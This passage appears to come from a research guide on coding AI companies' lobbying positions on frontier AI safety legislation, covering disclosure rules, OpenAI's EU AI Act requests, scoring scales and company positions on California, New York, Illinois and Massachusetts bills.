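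Colorado requires the most useful record. Clients there report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill. *Legislative Positions*, a short guide for lobbyists from the Colorado Secretary of State, explains how to date each position. A lobbyist enters a date range for every position a client held during the month, with up to five changes, and the next month's form starts with the last position already filled in. In the guide's example, a client supports a bill until March 15, 2016 and monitors it for the rest of March, so the April form starts with "monitoring".

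The dates let a coder match a company's position to the versions of a bill. If a company moves from "amending" to "supporting" the day after a committee weakens the audit clause, it probably wanted a weaker clause. Because the form is pre-filled, a careless lobbyist can keep reporting an outdated position for months. "Amending" and Montana's "modification" are also ambiguous, because a company that wants a stricter bill and one that wants a looser bill would tick the same box.

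New York requires lobbyists to report bill numbers but not positions. Two matching bills, S9557 in the Senate and A9559 in the Assembly, would require them to report whether they support a measure, support it with proposed amendments, oppose it, or oppose it unless it is amended. The requirement would cover legislation, rule-making and executive orders, and lobbyists would also have to report which spending items they supported or opposed. The bills were still proposals on April 28, 2026, when Reinvent Albany published a memo urging their passage.

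The two options that mention amendments are especially useful because they show which side a company is on while it asks for changes. The bills would matter more for AI than the existing rules do, because New York is one of three states with a frontier safety law and none of the five states in the memo has one. New York's form still wouldn't show the amendments themselves, but adding uploads like Wisconsin's would largely fix that.

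### What OpenAI asked Brussels for

The best-documented case of an AI company's private requests contradicting its public statements comes from Europe. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents about the EU's AI Act that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The Act puts its heaviest requirements, including traceability and human oversight, on systems it classes as "high risk". In 2022, lawmakers were considering amendments that could have put general-purpose systems like OpenAI's GPT-3 in that class.

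Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high risk by default. An official with direct knowledge of the contacts told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like." On this evidence alone, a coder could record a complaint but not a request.

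In September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper that included replacement wording, so the paper goes at the top of the ranking. Its requests differ enough to need separate codes.

The most important request concerned an exemption from the high-risk rules. Under one draft, a provider of a general-purpose system was exempt if its instructions excluded high-risk uses, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused." OpenAI objected that a provider could keep the exemption by deliberately not looking for misuse. Its alternative dropped that exception and required the provider to periodically assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

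OpenAI was right about the incentive. But under its wording, a company that knew people could misuse its model would stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its precautions were reasonable. OpenAI proposed no outside check on whether they were. Compared with the draft, OpenAI's wording is opposition, partly offset by two new duties.

Another of OpenAI's requests is harder to code. The draft required a new assessment whenever a provider substantially modified a system, and OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety. If the provider later had reason to think such a change did harm, it would have to undo the change and go through the assessment before trying again. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw should be able to fix it that day, so someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk might well prefer OpenAI's version. Because the exemption also reduces a regulatory burden, "mixed"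 seems a fair code.

The remaining requests have little to do with catastrophe. OpenAI opposed classing its models as high risk for producing output that could pass for human work, and preferred to rely on the Act's existing disclosure rules. It wanted narrower categories for education and employment, so that drafting a job advertisement wouldn't count as high risk. It also backed a faster way to add new high-risk uses to the list, and welcomed a proposal to let the Commission remove others.

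Even the first request only partly concerns a catastrophic-risk measure. The high-risk class was mostly about health, safety and fundamental rights, though some of its duties would also have been useful against a dangerous model. Coding the whole white paper as "opposed catastrophic-risk regulation" therefore overstates OpenAI's opposition.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded very different in public. In May 2023, he told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke licences. The same month, he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the warning.

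Altman's request for licences doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's white paper, though it looks like hypocrisy. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now made that charge well. He summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate" and pointed out that OpenAI boasted of its safety practices but resisted making them a legal minimum. But the white paper was about GPT-3, whereas Altman was asking for licences for the most powerful systems, and someone can consistently want strict rules for those and light ones for GPT-3. The white paper also came eight months before the Senate hearing, and ChatGPT was released in between.

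There is less evidence from 2023 itself. At a meeting in March, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission. A spokesperson also told Perrigo that OpenAI supported the late creation of a separate category for "foundation models", with fewer duties than high-risk systems. That position overlaps in time with Altman's speeches, so it is the better one to compare with them.

The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out both the default high-risk wording and the amendment on human-seeming content. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's lobbying contributed. A request should be coded the same way whether or not lawmakers grant it, because the code records what the company asked for.

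OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had invited it to write and that it had commented on the draft as it then stood. Anthropic defended its October draft in a similar way. An invitation explains why a company put something in writing without changing what it asked for.

The episode also shows why a coder should check the original document. In a July 2025 table of company positions, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cites Perrigo's article for the statement that OpenAI lobbied in 2023 over "foundation models like GPT-4". The requests in the white paper date from 2022 and concern GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E. The institute also states that OpenAI tried to delay transparency requirements and limit liability, but neither request appears in the white paper. OpenAI may have done so elsewhere, but a coder would need a source for that.

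Three years later, OpenAI promises in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* to keep strengthening its compliance as the Act takes effect, but complying with a law already in force is not evidence that a company wanted it.

### Calls for rules that name no bill

Altman's Senate testimony described an agency, but there was no bill for him to endorse. In the autumn of 2026, several chief executives made even vaguer calls, and one more detailed one.

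In June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to act. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed placing evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's, having democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace, and coordinating with China. Altman and xAI's Elon Musk responded favourably. However, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump had dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

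On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

None of these calls names a bill, but some are more specific than others. A coder can treat a call as a request when the speaker says who must do what and who would enforce it. Altman's and Musk's replies don't meet that test, so the right entry is "general support, no measure". Amodei's September essay is specific about evaluators but vague about the government's role. The November essay is the most specific. One of its proposals is a legally required wait before a new model can help build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed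 Limit on AI Building AI*, gives the length as 60 to 90 days, which a coder can compare with the terms of a bill.

The entry should still rank below a markup or a letter to a committee. Amodei published both essays on his own website, and a published article is not a lobbying contact under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The essays are evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists might be asking for, but the coder should look for the requests themselves.

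It is hard to say how much people risked by making these calls. With the president hostile and Congress inactive, a company could call for regulation without much danger of getting it, but the same hostility made the call awkward for anyone who needed the administration's goodwill. According to Parekh, Anthropic also acted without waiting for Congress, adopting a 14-day version of the waiting period and delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Fourteen days is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require, so a critic can call it a gesture, but it is still better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

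General calls become more useful once a matching bill appears. For example, the SAFE AI Act's provisions for embedded evaluators and limits on the growth of capabilities come close to two of Amodei's five principles. If Anthropic's lobbyists support those provisions, his essay will have been a fair guide to the company's lobbying. If they ask Congress to remove them, the coder should record opposition and keep the essay on file with that entry. The same test applies to Altman's and Musk's companies, though there is less to compare their lobbying with.

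Coders should not read much into public appearances. Musk and the heads of Nvidia and Meta joined Trump for a press briefing after a White House meeting on AI in late September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Appearing with a president who opposes new rules is not a request, so it does not change the position Musk took two weeks earlier.

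### Conflicts and silence

When two pieces of evidence seem to conflict, the coder should first check that they concern the same provision at about the same time. This check resolves much of the apparent conflict in OpenAI's case. If a conflict remains, the coder codes the provision according to the higher-ranked evidence and lists the other item as contradicting evidence.

A later request of equal or higher rank replaces an earlier one from the later request's date onwards, but the earlier entry stays unchanged. A later speech doesn't replace an earlier markup, because otherwise a company could offset a year of lobbying with one favorable interview. An explicit withdrawal is the exception. When Amodei conceded in December that his company's draft went too far in overriding state law, the October request stopped being a reliable guide to what Anthropic currently wanted, even though Anthropic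 had not yet circulated new text. Anonymous accounts of private meetings should prompt the coder to look for documents, but they shouldn't change a code on their own.

A classification also needs a rule for silence, because most companies say nothing about most bills. The Future of Life Institute prints "No publicly available information found" where its search turned up nothing. The phrase appears for Anthropic on the EU AI Act, for xAI on federal preemption, and in every row for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The label avoids the common mistake of recording silence as neutrality, which is a position a company has to take, like "monitoring" in Colorado.

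The phrase lumps together cases that a coder should keep apart. DeepSeek may have no lobbyists working on a US state preemption bill, whereas a company that lists the bill on its LD-2 but says nothing about it in public has lobbied. The coder should record the second case as "lobbied, direction unknown", and any later analysis should treat it as missing data, not as a zero. Every entry for silence should also say when and where the coder searched, so that someone with a better source can correct it.

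A company's silence can't count as opposition, even if it looks suspicious. At most, a coder should note when a company has called for a kind of rule in general and then said nothing about a bill that contains it.

### Whether motive should change the code

Many people think the autumn's calls for regulation should not count as support, because the companies stood to gain. This worry is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it.

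David Sacks, who chairs the president's science advisory council and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, made the argument in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply to Amodei and Altman, which was that they are the frontier, so they can simply "agree not to build it". He wrote that they should not seek a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process that would supersede product liability. He advised letting liability and the market discipline them.

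Regulation could benefit the leading AI companies in several ways. Approval regimes have fixed costs, which a rich company bears more easily than a start-up. An antitrust waiver could let the leading labs agree to compete less, and government approval might shield a company from lawsuits. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a slowdown might suit it even if Amodei's concern was genuine. When Amodei published his November essay, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to Parekh. That fits the theory that Anthropic would benefit, but the shares had dipped below their offer price the week before, and one morning's trading is weak evidence.

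The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, and investors in AI may profit from light regulation. If self-interest disqualifies Amodei's support for rules, it should also disqualify Sacks's opposition. A coder who applied this principle consistently could code hardly anyone.

The classic account of such alliances is Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists wanted laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same laws because they sold more when the legal shops were shut. A coder who classified by motive would count the Baptists as supporters of Sunday closing but not the bootleggers, although both wanted the same law.

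Yandle's story also shows that the form of rule someone prefers can reveal their motive. The bootlegger wants legal sellers closed on Sundays but doesn't want the police to stop people from drinking. For an AI bill, the coder can check whether the company's wording would shield it from lawsuits, whether small rivals would bear the same costs, and whether the rule would bind the company itself. A coder can test Sacks's charge about liability against the text, but not a general suspicion of Amodei.

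Scholars have argued for decades over a related question, why some American employers supported the Social Security Act in the 1930s. Peter Swenson's *Capitalists against Markets* (2002) argues that many had sincere economic reasons, since firms that already paid for benefits gained if their cheaper competitors had to pay as well. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson answered in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that the Depression had weakened employers and moved decisions to Washington, where employers could no longer threaten to move to another state. In their view, much of the support was an attempt to shape a law that employers could not stop.

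In *The "Problem of Preferences"* (2012), David Broockman argued that one can distinguish genuine from strategic business support by checking whether business's position changes with the chances of legislation. He concluded that business support for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, was largely strategic.

A coder can apply his method to AI. Amodei called for rules in June and September, when the administration was hostile and no federal bill was close to passing, so inevitability doesn't explain those calls very well. His November essay came after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, when some kind of law was more likely. The earlier calls make Anthropic's case stronger than that of a company that first supports rules in 2027. State laws weaken it a little, since a company that already faces rules in three states may want a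 federal one for convenience.

Coding the request alone makes sense because the coder can see it, while motive is a guess. Critics can find a selfish motive for any position, saying that a company opposes a bill to protect its profits or supports it to keep out rivals. If every possible action confirms that the company is selfish, coding its motive adds no information. The request is also what reaches the legislator, and an aide can use a sensible audit clause whatever the company hoped to gain by sending it. Motive therefore belongs in its own column, with evidence of who would bear the costs, when the company changed its position, and what it gave up without a law requiring it to.

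The best objection to taking a company's support at face value is that readers use these classifications to predict what companies will do next, and sincere supporters behave differently from strategic ones. A company that backs a bill only because it expects to lose may oppose it again when the odds change, or ask the agency to weaken the rules after the bill passes, when fewer people are watching. Taking its support at face value also suggests that the law passed because of industry's goodwill, when the credible threat of something worse may have been the reason. Recording motive in a separate column doesn't fully solve this, because most readers will look only at the label.

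The objection is strong enough to change how a coder presents the result. If a company opposed a measure until it was likely to pass, the label should include that earlier opposition, as in "supports since June, previously opposed". The coder then doesn't have to guess at motive, and the reader gets most of what they would want for a prediction.

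## Coding a company's position on a bill

A label such as "previously opposed" depends on someone's decision that a particular letter counted as opposition. That decision is difficult when a company praises a bill's purpose but asks the legislature to remove half of the bill. InfluenceMap, which has archived more than 150,000 pieces of evidence on climate lobbying, uses a scale that is a good starting point but needs some changes to work on AI bills.

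### LobbyMap's scale and weights

For its LobbyMap platform, InfluenceMap marks each piece of evidence separately, including a company's responses to specific government proposals.

| Mark | Name | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Strongly supporting | Strong support, or pressing for a stricter policy |
| +1 | Supporting | General or high-level support |
| 0 | No position or mixed position | Unclear whether the company supports the policy |
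| −1 | Not supporting | Lack of support, or support with major conditions that would weaken the policy |
| −2 | Opposing | Opposition |

Assigning a −1 takes the most judgement. Companies that want to weaken a bill usually begin by saying that they share its goals, so a coder who is swayed by the opening will enter +1. InfluenceMap's rule gives a negative mark to support that is conditional on major changes that would weaken the bill, however warmly it is worded.

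The marks then go into a grid, with climate topics down the side and types of source across the top. Analysts rate each item's importance from 0 to 10 against other evidence of the same type on the same topic, so a detailed reply to a regulator counts for more than a one-paragraph reply. Newer evidence also counts for more, and evidence over three years old counts for little. Cells with nothing from the last five years drop out. Each cell also has a weight. Among the sources, replies to official consultations and statements by top management have the most weight, and positions on specific policies have more weight than general views about regulation.

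Someone coding positions on AI bills should copy the scale and the importance rating, but not all of the weights. The most obvious problem is the heavy weight on top management. It makes some sense for climate, where a chief executive's speech may be an attempt to influence a government, but speeches by the heads of AI companies are weak evidence of a position on a bill because they seldom mention one.

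Missing evidence can distort a company's score. If analysts search a square and find nothing, they mark it "Not Scored" and the software spreads its weight equally over the other squares in the row. Suppose, using invented figures, that consultation replies carry 40 percent of a row, executives' statements 40 percent and the company's website 20 percent. If a company's executives and website both earn +1 and it has no consultation reply on file, it scores +1 for the row. If a freedom of information request then turns up a reply marked −2, the score falls to −0.2, even though the company's lobbying was the same in both cases.

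InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* reasonably defends spreading the weight of missing evidence over the rest, because a company shouldn't lose marks for staying out of policies that don't affect it. InfluenceMap also withholds a company's score when there is very little activity to judge. But AI companies make most of their requests in private, so spreading the weight would shift it from those requests to speeches.

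Old evidence should count for less in judging where a company stands now, and five years is a long time in this field (ChatGPT is only four years old). But evidence of a company's position on a 2024 bill shouldn't lose weight with age, because that position is a fact about 2024.

InfluenceMap also uses a government proposal as a benchmark only if it is close to its original intent and companies have not already reshaped it significantly. Very few bills would meet that standard after a few months in a legislature, so the practical approach is to code each version of a bill separately.

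### A coding sheet for bills

Each row of the sheet should record one company's position on one dated version of a bill. The example column uses Anthropic's first formal position on SB 1047, the 2024 California safety bill.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Bill number, section and date of the text | SB 1047, text before August 15, 2024 |
| Timing | Date of the position and the stage the bill had reached | Summer 2024, before the Assembly Appropriations Committee acted |
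| Source | Who spoke, and in what kind of document | Company letter with a registered position |
| Stance | +2 to −2, against that version | −1 |
| Requested changes | One line each: stricter, looser or unclear | Abolish the new state AI office: looser |
| Effect of the measure | Whether it adds to or subtracts from current law, and how much | Adds a lot |
| If there is no mark | Silent, none found or not searched | Does not apply |

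Registered positions are fairly easy to convert to marks. "Support" with a letter urging passage gets +2, and praise without a request gets +1. "Concerns" gets −1, as does "support if amended" when the amendments would loosen the bill. "Oppose" and "oppose unless amended" both get −2, because in both cases the company is asking legislators to vote against the current text. The coder should still record the exact wording, because a company that writes "oppose unless amended" is indicating that amendments could change its position.

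The label "support if amended" is as ambiguous as Colorado's "amending", so the coder needs to read the letter stating the position. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, as "support if amended" on SB 1047. Anthropic chose the same label some weeks later.

The last field is for companies without a stated position. "Silent" means the company lobbied without revealing whether it supported or opposed the bill, "none found" is entered with the place and date of the search, and a blank means nobody has looked. A company that has declared itself neutral is scored 0 instead.

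A company's average score should include bills on which it took a neutral position, but not bills on which it was silent. If a company opposed one bill at −2 and stayed silent on three others, coding the silences as zeros would give it an average of −0.5 and make it look moderate.

### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest models to adopt a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for repeat offences.

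No frontier developer appeared under its own name in the committee's June 2024 list, though trade associations had already registered their opposition. Over the summer, Google registered "oppose unless amended", coded −2, and Meta registered "concerns", coded −1. The −1 may understate Meta's opposition, since Meta wrote to Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint.

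OpenAI opposed the bill outright. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) quotes OpenAI's warning that the bill could "stifle innovation", and in the Reuters story the company argues that the federal government should regulate AI. The code is −2. The argument about federal regulation deserves a note beside the code, because OpenAI supported another California AI bill, AB 3211, at about the same time, explaining that states had a role to play. The commentary *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* objects that the two bills were about equally federal in reach.

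Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly supported the bill on August 26. xAI therefore gets +1, with a note that Musk was speaking for himself.

Anthropic's position is hard to code. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists some of the changes Anthropic requested in its "support if amended" letter. Anthropic wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have written guidance for developers, and to drop the identity checks on customers buying very large amounts of cloud computing. It wanted no penalties for violations that had not led to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. It also wanted to remove criminal penalties and words like "perjury". All of these changes would loosen the bill, so the stance is coded −1.

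On August 15 the Appropriations Committee passed an amended version. Six days later Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now roughly halfway between the original and what it had suggested. The division was gone and the state's power to act before any harm had occurred was much narrower. The identity checks had survived, as had incident deadlines that Anthropic considered too short and whistleblower protections that it considered open to abuse. (Legislators had expanded the whistleblower protections after a committee recommendation in June, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), so the bill had not moved in only one direction.)

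Anthropic wrote in the letter's best-known sentence that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but began the next sentence with "However, we are not certain of this". The rest of the letter sets out the arguments on each side and some principles for regulation. Dario Amodei, who signed it, never asks Newsom to approve the bill.

Axios called Anthropic's position on the bill cautious support. Consumer Watchdog blamed Anthropic's suggestions for weakening the bill in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, and in another post listed Anthropic with Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that "still don't like the bill".

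Anthropic's letter to Newsom seems better coded as +1, with low confidence and with 0 shown as the alternative. Newsom was going to decide whether the bill became law, and Anthropic volunteered to him that it was probably worth having, while the other large developers were telling him and the legislature the opposite. A coder who records only requests would enter 0, because the letter doesn't ask Newsom to sign or veto the bill. That is defensible, since someone can think a bill slightly better than nothing and still hope for a veto and a better bill the next year, which is more or less what happened.

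BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* shows that the Assembly amended the bill again on August 22, the day after Anthropic's letter. The Assembly passed it on August 28, the Senate agreed to the changes on August 29, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. Strictly speaking, the letter doesn't cover the text that reached him. The sensible course is to carry Anthropic's mark forward and label it "carried". Google's and Meta's marks need the same label because both companies took their positions before the August 15 changes.

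### Amendments that weaken a bill and help it pass

Anthropic's defenders can say that its amendments helped SB 1047. Amodei argued that the bill could never have passed in its original form. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic also argued that the science of AI safety was too young for a state office to write detailed rules. It preferred to let developers work out what a good safety plan was, and to make them liable for disasters according to the quality of their plans. If Anthropic was right, removing the office made the bill better as well as more likely to pass.

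The case against is that a power to act before harm occurs is the most valuable part of a law against catastrophe. A company that helps cause a thousand deaths may not have enough money to pay the damages, and a company that knows this has less reason to be careful than the size of the damages suggests.

When a company argues that an amendment weakening the government's powers would help a bill pass, the coder records the amendment as "looser" and puts the argument in a note. Coding the amendment as helping the bill pass would require knowing what would have happened without it, which is hard to establish. For example, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models and might give the public false confidence, and none of the changes Anthropic reportedly requested would have met that objection.

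A company's behavior after it gets its amendments is much easier to check. Anthropic got about half of what it wanted, and its position moved from −1 to +1. If a company gets its amendments and still opposes the bill, its lobbying has only weakened the bill, and a coder can fairly record that in the entry.

Opponents sometimes ask for stricter terms. The trade groups that took an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53, California's follow-up to SB 1047, complained that it left out small developers of dangerous models. Covering those developers would have made the bill broader and probably harder to pass. The request is coded as "stricter", but the stance stays at −2.

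### SB 53 and praise after the vote

SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 did. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The bill sets no standard for what the framework has to achieve.

The bill had been stronger earlier in the summer. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept developers' assessments of models in internal use out of public view. These changes appeared in print on September 5, 2025.

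Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the committee's register for the September text, and it urged the legislature to pass the bill, so it gets +2. The summary of supporters and opponents in the committee's July analysis lists no AI developer. The register therefore shows that Anthropic backed the version without audits, but not that it wanted the audits removed. Anthropic also wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did, so the "effect" field should read "adds a little".

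OpenAI instead wrote to Newsom. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) quotes the letter, which urged California to harmonise with federal and global frameworks and not add requirements of its own. The September text partly does this by letting a state office accept a federal rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. OpenAI wanted more deference than that, and the quoted passages set no condition about strictness. A score of −1 fits, although a coder who reads the letter as asking for no state law at all would enter −2.

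Google, Meta and xAI are not on the register. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions since the amendments, so a coder using only that document can record no more than "none found on the register, September 11, 2025".

Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, with room for improvement, after the legislature had passed it. Praise can still matter while a bill is on the governor's desk, and this governor had vetoed the previous year's bill. Meta should therefore get a dated +1 for that stage and no score for the months when legislators were deciding what the bill would contain. Praise that comes after a governor has signed should be recorded as "accepts the law", with no score for the bill. Otherwise, a company could spend a session getting a bill weakened, welcome the result, and be listed as a supporter.

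### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Like SB 53, the version it passed required a safety framework and incident reports, but it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. The state has since enacted its law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and Illinois's legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

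Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work, criticised the RAISE Act in 2025 while the company was backing SB 53. He registered no position, so his criticism is coded as −1 on weak evidence. It is still useful because the two bills were similar, differing mainly in the deadline and the fines. Anthropic's support for transparency laws evidently had limits, which most likely concerned those two provisions.

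Illinois's SB 3444 is labelled a safety act, but it would limit AI developers' liability for the harm their models cause. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it, so a coder who relied on the title would wrongly classify OpenAI as supporting catastrophic-risk measures and Anthropic as opposing them.

In the "effect" field, the coder records whether a provision adds to current law (+1) or subtracts from it (−1), then multiplies the company's stance by that value. People in Illinois can already sue a company that injures them, so a limit on liability subtracts from current law. OpenAI's support for the limit is therefore scored as negative on catastrophic-risk measures, and Anthropic's opposition as positive. Any duty in the same bill to publish safety information would add to current law and needs its own row.

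If a bill limits liability for companies that publish a plan, "subtracts" is the right entry unless the protection depends on how good the plan is. SB 1047 tied liability to the quality of the plan, which gave companies a reason to write a good one. A shield that any published plan can earn removes that incentive. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval, and it named stronger liability for catastrophes as one possible remedy. The serious argument for limiting liability is that companies that fear lawsuits have reason not to write down what could go wrong with their models, so more of them may publish honest test results if the law protects them when they do.

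Illinois also enacted a law that requires an outside audit every year. Some accounts give its bill number as SB 3261 and others as SB 315. Both could be right for different dates, because Illinois legislators often put new text into a bill that is already moving. A coder should cite the enacted law and match each position to the bill's text rather than its number, because a letter about SB 3261 may concern wording that never became law.

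### Massachusetts and the argument over copying

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed the strictest of these proposals. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the bill would require leading developers to undergo an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days. The reviewers would assess the dangers regardless of the developer's own guidelines, looking for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

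The Massachusetts proposal to require independent AI evals is Section 164 of S.3228, an economic development bill. The coder should record a company's position on that section rather than on the whole bill, because many companies may want the rest passed for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The House passed its own version 148 to 2 without such a section (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The two chambers have been negotiating since July 30, and the bill dies if they don't agree by January 5, 2027.

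Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" in a public post, so its entry is +2. OpenAI warned against the proposal. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* puts Google on OpenAI's side, but the split alone doesn't show how strongly Google objected, so Google's entry is "negative, strength unclear".

OpenAI wants states to adopt a uniform standard similar to the Illinois law. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency causes confusion without making anyone safer. He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and reassembling it every few months. OpenAI also argues that the reviews would delay the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the attacks legislators worry about.

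This argument has considerable merit. Developers generally release one model for the whole country, so a dozen states could each pay to examine the same model. If each state goes further than the last, the strictest one in effect sets the rules for everybody, including people who can't vote there. OpenAI also isn't asking for the weakest law available. California's law has no audit requirement, so a state that copied Illinois's would go further than California.

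When one law is simply stricter than another, a developer can satisfy both by following the stricter one, which weakens the argument about confusion. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Ryan also doesn't make clear why a review every 120 days would delay a release when the state can't act on the findings. The car inspection analogy partly undermines Fowler's argument, because the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own guidelines, so a company with poor guidelines can pass every year.

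Anthropic shares OpenAI's view that the federal government should ideally handle frontier AI, rather than leave it to a patchwork of state rules. But in its letter on SB 53, Anthropic added that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed, and it has since urged states to pass more stringent laws as long as there is no federal standard. Amodei has argued that the state laws build on one another. California requires companies to publish plans, Illinois requires a check that they follow them, and Massachusetts would require a check of whether the models are dangerous.

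The position fits what Anthropic wrote in 2024, when it suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. It also fits Anthropic's objection to enforcement before harm. The Massachusetts bill, though called the "strongest" in the country, requires reviews but gives no power to stop anything, and Anthropic had worked to narrow that power in SB 1047. The federal draft that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden the Massachusetts reviews, but it gets its own row and doesn't cancel the +2.

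OpenAI's code depends on whether the coder compares its request with current law or with Section 164. Massachusetts has no frontier law, so copying Illinois's would add to current law. Compared with Section 164, the request would keep the annual compliance review, which is also in the Senate text, but drop the independent evaluations, which are the section's main point. The coder enters −2 for the evaluations and, on a separate row, +1 for the annual review.

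### The positions side by side

For each bill, the table uses the version that the evidence is about. For SB 3444, it shows the direction after the multiplication described above. A blank cell means "not searched" and should not count as silence.

| Bill and version | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, before August 15, 2024 | −1, "support if amended" | | −2, "oppose unless amended" | −1, "concerns" | |
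| California SB 1047, from August 15, 2024 | +1, low confidence | −2 | −2, carried | −1, carried | +1, Musk personally |
| California SB 53, text of September 5, 2025 | +2 | −1 | None found on register | None found on register; +1 after the legislature's vote | None found on register |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | −1, Clark's remarks | | | | |
| Illinois SB 3444, liability limits | Positive, opposed the bill | Negative, backed the bill | | | |
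| Illinois audit law, 2026 | | Accepts the law, wants it copied | | | |
| Massachusetts S.3228, Section 164 | +2 | −2 on independent evaluations, +1 on annual review | Negative, strength unclear | | |

Adding up a column would be a mistake because the same score can reflect support for very different requirements. Anthropic's +2 for SB 53 reflects support for writing down what it already did, while its +2 for Section 164 reflects support for letting outsiders examine its models three times a year. The evidence is also weaker towards the bottom of the table, where most entries rest on press reports. A coder with time to improve only one cell should probably choose Google's on Massachusetts, since the chambers are still negotiating and there could be a letter to the conferees.

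## Coding large numbers of filings by machine

Filling in that table meant reading letters and committee registers for five companies and a few bills. Congress handles too many bills to code them all this way. In April 2025, a research team with seed funding from MIT released a dataset of the positions 12,032 organisations took on 42,475 federal bills between 2009 and 2022. Software inferred most of these positions from lobbying reports, and the method works much better for some kinds of lobbying than for others.

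### From a line of text to a position

The team split the issue descriptions in the quarterly reports into separate lines and kept those that included a bill number, which left about 1.4 million line-bill pairs. They then narrowed these to lines with a word that hints at a position, such as "endorse", "defeat", "advocate" or "watch". They based the word list on states' definitions of lobbying, including Colorado's guidance.

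GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, then labelled each remaining line with one of five words: support, oppose, amend, monitor or mention. Its input was the line and the bill's number and titles. "Mention" was for lines that named a bill without showing what the filer wanted.

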